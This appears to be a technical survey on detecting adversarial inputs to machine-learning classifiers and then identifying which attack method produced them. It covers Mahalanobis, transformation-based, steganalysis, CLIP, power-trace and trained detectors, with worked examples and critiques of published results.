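# Detecting adversarial inputs and identifying the attack method in two stages

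## Adversarial inputs, attack methods and the two questions

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most papers call it an adversarial example. In a typical case from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a whale, but outputs "turtle" after a faint pattern is added. The idea is older than deep learning. Researchers were fooling spam filters with doctored e-mails in 2004, as Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A decade later, people were surprised by how little an attacker has to change to fool a deep neural network.

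A defender can try to harden the model under attack (the target model), or leave it unchanged and inspect its inputs. The two-stage defence takes the second approach. The first stage, detection, classifies each input as clean or adversarial. The second stage, identification, identifies the attack method (the algorithm that computed the alteration) behind each input flagged as adversarial. Sometimes it identifies only the attack family, a group of methods that share a working principle or leave similar traces.

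### The perturbation and its size

The clean input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the samples of a sound wave. The adversarial input is x' = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) write the attack method as a function, δ = A(x, f, ε), which takes the clean input, the target model f and a limit ε on the size of the change, and returns the perturbation.

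The size of δ can be measured in several ways. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures for images. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which deals with speech, also uses L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

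A toy model shows how these come apart. Take a picture of four grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies the pixels by the weights (4, −2, 2, −1), adds up the results and subtracts 0.50. A negative score means class A and a positive score class B. The clean picture scores −0.20, so it belongs to class A. Either of the following perturbations turns it into class B:

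| Perturbation δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The two perturbations have the same L2 size, but an attacker who must keep L∞ below 0.04 can use only the upper one, and an attacker who may change only one pixel can use only the lower one. These limits are all approximations of "too small to notice", and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

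The toy example also shows why small changes are enough. In the upper row, every pixel moves by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score, and the score rises by 0.03 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.27. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the general argument that, with n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the score can shift by εmn while no single value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so even a tiny ε can shift the score a lot. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label.

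### How the attack methods shape the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from the same paper. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel increases the loss. FGSM keeps only this sign and sets δ = ε · sign(gradient), so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, as in the upper row of the table. The resulting perturbation has a crude shape but takes only one gradient computation.

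The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time, recomputed the gradient, and clipped any pixel that had moved more than ε from its original value. Pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way end up between −ε and +ε, so the perturbation is finer than FGSM's. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the allowed region, often with several restarts. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers frequently treat BIM and PGD as one method. This complicates attempts to identify which of the two was used.

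Mądry and colleagues also found that when they restarted PGD many times on the same image, the runs ended at about the same loss, but the perturbations were at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. A defender therefore can't identify PGD by looking up a fixed pattern and would have to rely on statistical traces, if PGD leaves any.

DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear around the current input, takes the shortest step (in L2) to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the input across the boundary. It has no budget ε. On the toy model it would return a perturbation of about (0.033, −0.016, 0.016, −0.008), which changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's on average, and roughly ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large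 collection of photographs. For this comparison they set FGSM's ε just high enough to fool the model on 90% of inputs.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for a small perturbation δ by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ). Here f is a penalty that is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs the label the attacker wants, and a search over c balances the two terms. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 optimisation steps each. The choice of norm affects how the perturbation is distributed across pixels. The L2 version spreads slight changes over many pixels. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until only a small set can still change. An older method, JSMA, also alters few pixels, but it builds up its set greedily from a map of which pixels most affect the output.

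All of these methods need gradients from inside the model, but query-based attacks use only its outputs. Some, such as ZOO, estimate the gradient from the model's output probabilities. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the final label. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and uses binary search to find a point on the class boundary between that input and the original. It then tries many small random changes around that point, notes which side of the boundary each falls on, and averages them into an estimated gradient direction. It takes a step in that direction, searches back to the boundary, and repeats. The earlier Boundary Attack also moves along the boundary, but it discards random steps that fail. Perturbations from such attacks probably carry some leftover randomness from the probing and end very close to the boundary.

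Patch attacks stretch the definition because the alteration is slight only in area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replace one region of the image with a conspicuous printed pattern, so δ is zero outside the patch and can be any size inside it. When their sticker was placed on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They trained the patch over many images, positions and rotations, so it also works in scenes it was not trained on.

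Different recipes need not leave distinguishable results, but there is evidence that they often do. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* is a recent example from network security:

 the second-stage classifier in this 2026 paper named the method behind flagged traffic with an accuracy of 0.97. It made almost no mistakes on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO, and somewhat more on CW, HopSkipJump and JSMA. Every attack in that test was one the classifier had seen in training.

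### The two questions, formally

A deployed defence receives only the input x, without the clean original or δ to compare it with. The detector is a function g(x) with values in {clean, adversarial}. It usually computes a suspicion score and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. The identifier is a function h(x) with values in {1, …, K}, where each number stands for an attack method or family on its list. It runs only when g has flagged the input.

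In the notation of Gong and colleagues, detection means determining whether δ is zero, and identification means determining which A produced it. They consider detection simpler because a rough measure of distance from clean data can be enough, and they suggest using detection as a filter before finer diagnosis. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) go further and estimate the attack's settings, such as PGD's step size and number of steps.

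The list of K answers can be short. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for time series, has two answers: one for FGSM, BIM and similar gradient methods, and one for DeepFool, Boundary Attack and other methods that optimise or explore the boundary. No such list has an entry for "clean", so h gives the name of an attack to any clean input that g flags by mistake. If h is a closed-set classifier, which must choose among the attacks it was trained on, it also misnames any attack missing from the list. An open-set classifier may label such an attack as unknown.

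None of these algorithms succeeds every time, so researchers must decide whether to count failed attacks as adversarial in a test. Kurakin and colleagues call every image they process adversarial, while Villalba and colleagues keep only the attacks that turn a correct label into an incorrect one. Error rates under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 clean inputs and 100 from each of three attack methods. The confusion matrix below uses invented counts. Each row is a true class, and each column is the pipeline's answer.

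| Truth | Passed as clean | Named FGSM | Named PGD | Named CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| FGSM | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| PGD | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| CW | 20 | 0 | 4 | 76 |

The detector wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 clean inputs, a false-positive rate of 5%. It passed 30 of 300 adversarial inputs as clean, a false-negative rate of 10%. The identifier correctly named the attack method for 246 of the 270 adversarial inputs that reached it, an accuracy of 91%.

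The false negative and false positive rates both depend on the threshold. If the defender lowers it, false negatives might fall from 30 to 21 while false positives rise from 50 to 70. Both rates are then 7%, which is the equal error rate. The AUC summarises the detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the fraction of pairs of one adversarial and one clean input in which the adversarial input has the higher score. With 300 adversarial and 1,000 clean inputs, there are 300,000 pairs, so if the adversarial input scores higher in 294,000 of them, the AUC is 0.98. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

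Overall accuracy can hide high error rates on individual classes, which a confusion matrix shows. Villalba and colleagues sorted inputs to a speaker-recognition system into eight attack classes and a clean class, with 90.2% overall accuracy. But their classifier correctly identified only 42.7% of the PGD attacks with an L2 limit and labeled 46.5% of them as PGD with an L1 limit.

### Why anyone wants the name

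Detection alone lets a defender reject an input. One reason to also identify the attack method is that the best response may depend on it. Goebel and colleagues suggest retraining the target model on the kind of attack it faces, and *ReLATE+* uses the attack group to select a model that should handle such attacks.

The other reasons are closer to forensics. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made them the subject of a programme in 2020. In its solicitation notice of 10 July, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), DARPA sought techniques that automatically recover the "toolchains" behind attacks, meaning the tools and processes an attacker used. The programme covered falsified images, video, audio and text as well as attacks on machine learning, and it included databases of known toolchains. Investigators could use such a database to see which attack code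 is in circulation. Much early work on identification grew out of this programme. DARPA funded Villalba and colleagues through it, and Gong and colleagues adopted its name for the problem of recovering δ.

Identifying the attack method does not necessarily identify the attacker. On its programme page, *RED*, DARPA claims only that recovered tools "may aid in identifying an adversary", and the caution is sensible. Goebel and colleagues list four public libraries as sources for FGSM and PGD: Advertorch, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and CleverHans. Anyone can download them, so correctly identifying PGD reveals little about who used it. If an attacker writes new code, the attack may not match any entry in the database. The link between method and attacker is weaker still for patches because, as Brown and colleagues point out, one person can make a patch and post it online for others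 to print. Comparing attacks with each other might provide better evidence. Villalba and colleagues test whether two recordings carry the same attack, even one that has no name yet, so an investigator with a few samples from one attacker could look for more of that attacker's work.

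## The first stage: telling perturbed inputs from clean ones

A detector's suspicion score should measure something that attacks change but that varies little among clean inputs. Researchers have tried the target model's internal activations, the stability of its prediction, the statistics of the input, and features learned by a classifier from labelled clean and attacked examples. Recent detectors often combine these.

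### Distance from clean activations

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, its activations. An attack that changes the label must also change the activations near the output, even if the pixel values hardly change. A defender can therefore record the activations of many clean inputs and measure how far a new input's activations are from them.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Let z be the new input's activations at some layer, μ their mean over clean inputs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The score is the squared distance

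d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first has d = 1.1 and the second has d = 10. The second has a larger d because the two activations usually move in the same direction on clean inputs, and here they move in opposite directions.

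If the target model has several classes, the defender estimates a mean for each class and uses the smallest of the resulting distances. Lee and colleagues introduced this method to adversarial detection in 2018, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, give each class its own matrix and guard against bad samples in the clean data. In one version, they discard outliers by keeping only the subset of clean samples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Before estimating the matrices, they also randomly project the activations into fewer dimensions, since a large covariance matrix is hard to estimate and invert reliably.

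The refinement helps only sometimes. Zhang and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the older detectors against FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did worse than the 2018 version against CW and DeepFool. They suspect that unstable covariance estimates caused the drop, which is plausible because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class.

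The 2018 detector also did poorly in a later test. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran it on four image classifiers. Even after they tuned it separately for each attack, its AUC against CW and DeepFool ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. These attacks make small perturbations and stop soon after the label changes, so the activations may end up close to those of an ordinary, slightly ambiguous picture.

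Some defenders can't read the activations. For example, a manufacturer that licenses a model for a small device may receive only a compiled program. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) instead measure the device's power consumption, which varies with the numbers the chip is processing. They put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and record the voltage across it while the model computes its final layer. They then filter the signal to a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's own activity shows up.

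For each class, Paul and Zuzak record about 100 clean inputs, pick one recording at random as a template and correlate the others with it to measure normal behaviour. When a new input arrives, they correlate its recording with the template for the class that the model predicted, and flag the input if the result is too far from normal. The method needs no attacked examples. They tested 318,400 clean and attacked inputs on two microcontrollers running small models for digits, photographs and spoken commands, using FGSM, PGD and CW for the attacks. They report 40 missed attacks and no false alarms. With all the processing on the chip, a decision takes about 2.6 milliseconds, including about one millisecond to run the model.

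These are by far the lowest error rates of any detector in this section, but the explanation for them needs more support. To show that abnormal activations cause the abnormal power readings, Paul and Zuzak took images of the digit 0 that attacks had made the model classify as 6, and measured how far their activations were from those of clean zeros. The activations of a genuine 6 would also be far from those of clean zeros, so this measurement doesn't isolate the effect of an attack. The detector also can't distinguish an attack from a failing or ageing chip, and the defender has to record new templates whenever the hardware or the model changes.

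### Change of prediction under a transformation

The second signal comes from running the target model twice, once on the received input and once on a slightly altered copy. The model usually still classifies a clean picture of a whale as a whale after mild blurring or rounding of pixel values. An adversarial input depends on a finely adjusted pattern, which the alteration may destroy.

For example, in the four-pixel model from the previous section, the first perturbation turned the clean picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), in class A, into (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87), in class B. Rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth leaves the clean picture unchanged but turns the adversarial one back into the clean picture. The adversarial picture's label therefore changes from B to A, which reveals the attack.

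The second perturbation changes only the first pixel, from 0.20 to 0.26. Rounding moves that pixel to 0.30 and raises the score from 0.04 to 0.20, so the picture stays in class B and the detector misses it. Rounding removes small changes spread over many pixels, but it can preserve or enlarge a bigger change to one pixel.

With a real classifier, the defender usually compares the full lists of class probabilities for the received input, p, and the transformed copy, q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over the classes. With natural logarithms, a change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) gives about 0.01, while a change from (0.70, 0.30) to (0.20, 0.80) gives about 0.58.

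Xu, Evans and Qi introduced the rounding approach in 2017, calling it feature squeezing, and used both reduced colour depth and smoothing. Others soon tried added noise, JPEG compression, shifting, flipping, rotation, shearing and rescaling. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, compared these transformations on ImageNet photographs attacked with CW, FGSM and BIM. They found that no single transformation reliably detected all the attacks, so they fed the scores from nine transformations into a small neural network, which detected attacks considerably better than any one transformation.

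Combining transformations takes more computation, because each one requires another run of the target model. Clean inputs near a class boundary also cause false alarms, since a mild alteration can change their label. An attacker can also push an input so far past the boundary that its new label doesn't change under the transformation. The CW attack has a confidence setting for this, but raising it makes the perturbation larger.

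A more recent related method, Attack as Detection (2024), measures how large a perturbation is needed to change the model's answer again. An input that an attack has moved just across a decision boundary should need only a small perturbation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this detector as a baseline in *FeatureLens*. Its accuracy was 90% to 92% when they trained and tested it on the same attack, and averaged about 83% to 84% when the attacks differed. Their own detector, which never runs the target model, did better in both cases.

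### Statistics of the raw input

Natural images are smooth in most places, so a pixel's neighbours largely predict its brightness. A perturbation disturbs this relationship between neighbouring pixels whether or not it fools the model. Hiding a message in an image has the same effect, and steganalysis, the field that detects such messages, had developed sensitive statistics for detecting it before adversarial inputs became a concern.

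In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied two of these sets of statistics to attacked photographs. The smaller set, SPAM, takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and records how often each difference follows each pair of preceding differences along a line. Differences from −3 to 3 have seven possible values, so there are 7³ = 343 such frequencies. SPAM averages them once over the horizontal and vertical directions and once over the diagonals, which gives 686 features. The larger set, SRM, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts patterns in the prediction errors, which gives 34,671 features. In both cases, a group of simple linear classifiers turns the features into a decision.

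The table shows the error rates on ImageNet photographs, with false positives before the slash and false negatives after it. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by at most two brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | SRM with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.1% / 5.7% | 2.4% / 2.2% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| BIM | 6.0% / 5.9% | 3.3% / 3.0% | 2.9% / 2.8% |
| DeepFool | 14.5% / 15.2% | 5.6% / 5.1% | 5.0% / 4.7% |
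| CW | 30.4% / 32.2% | 11.9% / 9.1% | 7.7% / 6.6% |

The weighting in the last column favors pixels that an attack would probably change. To find those pixels, Liu and colleagues attack the received image themselves, so they need to know which attack to imitate. For CW, they repeat the attack for each of 100 target classes, which makes the method slow.

That requirement is a problem for the whole design because every column comes from detectors trained and tested on the same attack. Liu and colleagues recommend running several detectors side by side, one for each well-known attack, but this could produce more false alarms than a single detector. With the four unweighted SRM detectors, at least one would flag between 11.9% of clean images, if the same images set off all four, and 23.2%, if no image set off more than one. The method also works poorly on small images such as those in CIFAR-10,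 which contain too few pixels for stable statistics.

Detectors can also use an input's frequency content. A Fourier transform separates gradual changes in brightness across an image from rapid ones, and many perturbations add energy to the rapid changes. Yang and colleagues use frequency features for images, and *ReLATE+* uses Fourier and wavelet features for time series.

Krakover and colleagues replace hand-made statistics with CLIP, a general-purpose model that maps images and sentences into the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a picture of a dog". They write ten descriptions of damaged images, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and measure a new image's similarity to each. From 200 clean images, they learn the normal range of the ten similarities and the direction in which these vary the most (the first principal component). The suspicion score is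 the new image's position along that direction.

This detector doesn't need the target model or attacked training images, and it takes about 9 milliseconds per image on a GPU. The next table gives its AUC on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for four target models. FGSM, PGD and the query-based Square attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Target model | FGSM | PGD | Square | CW | DeepFool |
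|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

The detector doesn't use the target model, but its results depend on which model the attacker targeted, because the same attack method produces different perturbations for different models.

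Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot, meaning that it needs no examples of the thing it detects. The finished detector needs none, but its design depended partly on attacked images. They chose the ten descriptions by their performance on validation data, and the choice mattered, because "A noisy image" sounds equally suitable but hardly separates clean from attacked images. They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the similarities. The results of that comparison, which used DeiT-Small, are identical to the DeiT-Small results in their main table, so the test on DeiT-Small was not independent of the choice. The effect is probably small, since averaging the similarities (after converting them to percentiles) would have lowered the mean AUC only from 0.925 to 0.910.

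### Classifiers trained on clean and attacked examples

A defender can also train a classifier to separate clean inputs from attacked ones, instead of choosing a signal. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for adversarial inputs to the target model, and Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to its inner layers. Carlini and Wagner tested both designs that year. According to the steganalysis paper by Liu and colleagues, the extra class worked only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the attached network only on CIFAR-10. An attacker could also fool the detection network in much the same way as the target model.

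Newer trained detectors use more carefully designed inputs for the classifier. *FeatureLens* reduces an image to 51 numbers. Nine describe its frequency content, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, and two describe its edges and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images. Yang and colleagues train a small standard classifier on these numbers. They tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines 100 decision trees and performed best.

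The experiments used 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images for each attack. When XGBoost was trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy was 99.75% for FGSM, 99.85% for PGD, 99.70% for CW and 99.50% for DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The share of energy in the middle frequencies and the evenness of the frequency spectrum were among the features that contributed most, so the classifier seems to use more than the high-frequency noise usually associated with attacks.

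Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in their feature space, but it shows only that a boundary can separate a single clean image from its adversarial version, which is true of any two different points. A detector needs one boundary that works for all images, and only the experiments provide evidence on whether one exists.

A trained classifier can also use the target model's activations. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records how information flows through the model for each input as a graph. The nodes are groups of activations that exceed a minimum strength, and the edges are the model's weights between them. A graph neural network then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial. Mahalanobis detectors typically summarise a layer by a mean and a covariance matrix, whereas this network can also learn from connections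 across layers.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ben Hmida and Khan trained one detector per attack on 800 clean and 800 attacked images, and tested it on 200 of each. Accuracy ranged from 96.75% for FGSM to 99% for SIA, an attack that transforms parts of the image. A single detector trained on all six attacks reached at least 99.75% on each. But the attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 in the CLIP experiments. A perturbation of that size is often plainly visible, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch subtle attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan also did not test CW or DeepFool.

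Speed is another obstacle. An average graph from the image classifier has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges, and takes up 5.3 megabytes. Ben Hmida and Khan measured 16 to 21 seconds to extract one graph, although elsewhere in the paper they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method for investigations after the fact, where a delay matters less.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, which the defender can set without any attacked examples. The defender chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, scores clean inputs that were not used to build the detector, and sets the threshold so that only that fraction of them scores above it.

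Suppose a defender uses the Mahalanobis score from the two-activation example, has 1,000 spare clean inputs and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Ten of the clean inputs should then score above the threshold. If the tenth-highest score is 9.3 and the eleventh-highest is 9.1, the defender can set the threshold at 9.2. The detector then flags the point (1, −1), which has d = 10, but not (1, 1), which has d = 1.1. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only one clean input may score above the threshold. If the two highest scores are 14.6 and 13.0, the defender can raise the threshold to about 13.8, but the detector then no longer flags (1, −1).

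The result is only an estimate. With ten clean inputs above the threshold, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%, and with only one, the estimate is very unreliable. It also assumes that future clean inputs resemble the spare ones. A new camera or different lighting can shift all the scores and cause many false alarms.

Clean data determines the detector's false-positive rate, but how many attacks it misses depends on the attack. AUC can be high even when the detector misses many of them. In the tests with matching attacks, Ben Hmida and Khan report an AUC of 0.996 for PGD, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector still missed 9.5% of the PGD images. It also missed 11% of the images from APGD, a stronger variant of PGD, and 1% of those from SIA.

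Setting a threshold by counting false alarms on clean inputs is impractical when the false-alarm rate must be very low. Paul and Zuzak flag an input when its p-value, the probability that a clean input would deviate at least as much, is below 0.00001. Counting would require several hundred thousand clean recordings for every class. Instead, they assume that the clean correlations follow a normal distribution and calculate the p-value from their mean and standard deviation. A statistical test on about 100 recordings per class found no departure from normality, but a sample that small provides almost no information about events expected once in 100,000 cases.

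The formula in *AdvScan* also can't be reconciled with its report of zero false alarms. It is the one-sample t-test, t = (x̄ − μ₀)/(s/√n), where s is the standard deviation and n the number of recordings. This tests whether the average of n values differs from a given number, but the detector has to judge one new value. With n = 100, the formula would flag every recording more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 64% of clean inputs. The usual formula for a single new value divides by s√(1 + 1/n) and would put the threshold at about 4.7 standard deviations, which fits the reported result much better. The program used in *AdvScan* may do something similar, but anyone who wants to reproduce the work should check this first.

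### Attacks held out of training

A defender rarely knows which attack will come next, so the most informative test leaves one attack out of training. The table compares matched and held-out results for three detectors. For the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, "matched" means Krakover and colleagues tuned it on the same attack they tested it on, and they report only the AUC.

| Detector | Training and test attacks match | Test attack held out |
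|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens (XGBoost), trained on PGD | PGD: accuracy 99.85%, AUC 0.999 | CW: accuracy 91.6%, AUC 0.998 |
| FeatureLens (XGBoost), trained on CW | CW: accuracy 99.7%, AUC 1.000 | DAmageNet: accuracy 89.8%, AUC 0.993 |
| NeuroTrace, tested on PGD | accuracy 97.75%, AUC 0.996 | accuracy 96.7%, AUC 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis on ResNet34, tested on PGD | AUC 0.915 | AUC 0.131 |
| Mahalanobis on ConvNeXt-Tiny, tested on PGD | AUC 0.973 | AUC 0.983 |

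In the FeatureLens rows, accuracy drops by eight to ten percentage points while the AUC barely changes. The detector still scores nearly every attacked image higher than nearly every clean one, but it scores the new attack lower than the attack it trained on, and many of the new scores fall below the old threshold. If the detector flags clean images as rarely as before, almost all the new errors are missed attacks. In the PGD-to-CW case, about one CW image in six would then go undetected. Choosing the threshold on clean data, for example to give a false-positive rate of 1%, might recover much of the lost accuracy, because the ranking is still good.

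The Mahalanobis detector fails differently on ResNet34. Its AUC of 0.131 is far below chance, so it usually rates PGD images as less suspicious than clean ones, and no threshold can fix that. Krakover and colleagues say this version has no knowledge of the attack. Its FGSM results are identical to those of the tuned version for all four target models, which suggests that they tuned it on FGSM and then applied it to the other attacks. Lee and colleagues' detector combines distances from several layers using learned weights, and weights that suit FGSM may give PGD images lower scores than clean ones. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the same procedure worked slightly better than tuning on PGD itself, and a defender could not have known in advance which outcome to expect.

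NeuroTrace appears to transfer best. Ben Hmida and Khan trained it on attacks that use the model's gradients and tested it on attacks that use only its outputs, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 100%. But the percentages are consistent with only 30 clean and 30 attacked images per test, and a detector that makes no errors on 30 attacked images could still miss close to 10% of attacked images in general. Oddly, the detector did better on FGSM after training on other attacks (100%) than after training on FGSM (96.75%). More varied training data or chance could explain this. The perturbations were also very large, which makes transfer easier.

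For the CLIP detector and AdvScan, every attack is held out in the sense that the finished detector contains no attacked examples. This avoids the risk of learning one attack's peculiarities, but both detectors still depend on the attack disturbing what they measure. The CLIP results show how a weak disturbance affects detection.

Krakover and colleagues examined why their detector struggles with CW and DeepFool. FGSM, PGD and BIM perturbations resemble random noise spread across the image, and CLIP is sensitive to noise. CW and DeepFool concentrate their changes along existing edges, where they look like ordinary detail. A simple wavelet-based noise estimator, run for comparison, had an AUC of at least 0.94 against FGSM on all four target models, but only 0.50 to 0.51 against CW and DeepFool. Many attacks can therefore be detected by the noise they add, but some of the most important ones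 show almost none. The 2018 steganalysis results show the same order of difficulty, with CW the hardest and DeepFool next.

FeatureLens seems to contradict this, since it ranks CW images almost perfectly after training on PGD alone. Its 51 features cover more than noise, so it may have found a trace that both attacks leave. But attack software also resizes, rescales and rounds images before saving them, and if the clean images did not go through the same steps, the classifier could have learned to recognise that processing instead. Running clean images through the attack program with the perturbation set to zero would distinguish the two explanations.

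The direction of transfer also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost on CW and tested it on PGD, accuracy was 99.35%, but training on PGD and testing on CW gave 91.6%. A boundary close enough to the clean images to catch a faint attack like CW will usually catch a cruder one like PGD too. This suggests including the faintest available attacks in the training data, though that doesn't guarantee good transfer, since the detector trained on CW did worst on DAmageNet. A held-out attack is also an easier test than an adaptive attacker, who would design the perturbation to evade the detector.

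## The second stage: recovering the perturbation and naming the attack

Naming the attack method requires information about the perturbation δ, but the defender receives only the sum x + δ, in which the image x is much stronger than δ. In the four-pixel example, the squared pixel values of the clean picture add up to 1.59. For the perturbation that moves every pixel by 0.03, they add up to 0.0036, about 440 times less. If a classifier is trained on x + δ, nearly all the differences between its training images come from what the pictures show rather than from the attacks.

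Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much this matters. They attacked photographs of ten kinds of objects with FGSM, two versions of PGD (with an L∞ and an L2 limit), the query-based Square attack and a patch attack. They used four values of the limit ε for every attack except the patch, which gave 17 attack classes. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to identify the attack class. It was right 99.4% of the time when trained on the true perturbations, but averaged only 54.8% when trained on the attacked images, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points between training runs.

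Some classifiers perform well using the image itself. Goebel and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled between 95% and 99.9% of PGD images for three combinations of settings, but only 76% of FGSM images with the smallest step size. Many other methods first estimate δ by reconstructing the clean image and subtracting the reconstruction from the received image. They then classify the difference, called the residual.

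### Reconstruction and subtraction in REDRL

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues built a system of this kind, called REDRL, in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021). Its reconstruction network, G, takes the received image x' and outputs an image of the same size that should be close to the clean original. They adapted G from a super-resolution network, which sharpens low-resolution images. Such networks often have a skip connection, which carries the input past some layers and adds it back later. Souri and colleagues left this out because it would also carry the perturbation into the output.

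REDRL then computes the residual r = x' − G(x'). Since x' = x + δ, this equals

r = δ + (x − G(x')).

The residual is therefore the true perturbation plus the reconstruction error. If G blurs a whale's skin, the lost texture ends up in r as if the attacker had added it. If G leaves part of the perturbation in its output, that part is missing from r.

Finally, an attack classifier (a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50) takes r and x' as inputs and outputs either "clean" or one of five attacks.

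Souri and colleagues train the two networks together by minimising a weighted sum of four losses. Two of these are cross-entropies, each equal to −log p, where p is the probability that a network gives to the right answer. This loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%.

| Loss | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Absolute difference between G(x') and the clean image | 0.01 |
| Feature | L2 distance between the activations that G(x') and the clean image cause in VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet | 0.1 |
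| Image class | Cross-entropy of the target model's prediction for G(x'), where the right answer is its label for the clean image | 1 |
| Attack class | Cross-entropy of the attack classifier's prediction, where the right answer is the true attack or "clean" | 1 |

The weights don't show how much each loss matters, because the losses have different scales. VGG16 and the target model stay fixed during training.

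The attack-class loss changes G as well as the classifier. Training therefore favours residuals that make the attacks easier to tell apart, even if they are not the most accurate estimates of δ.

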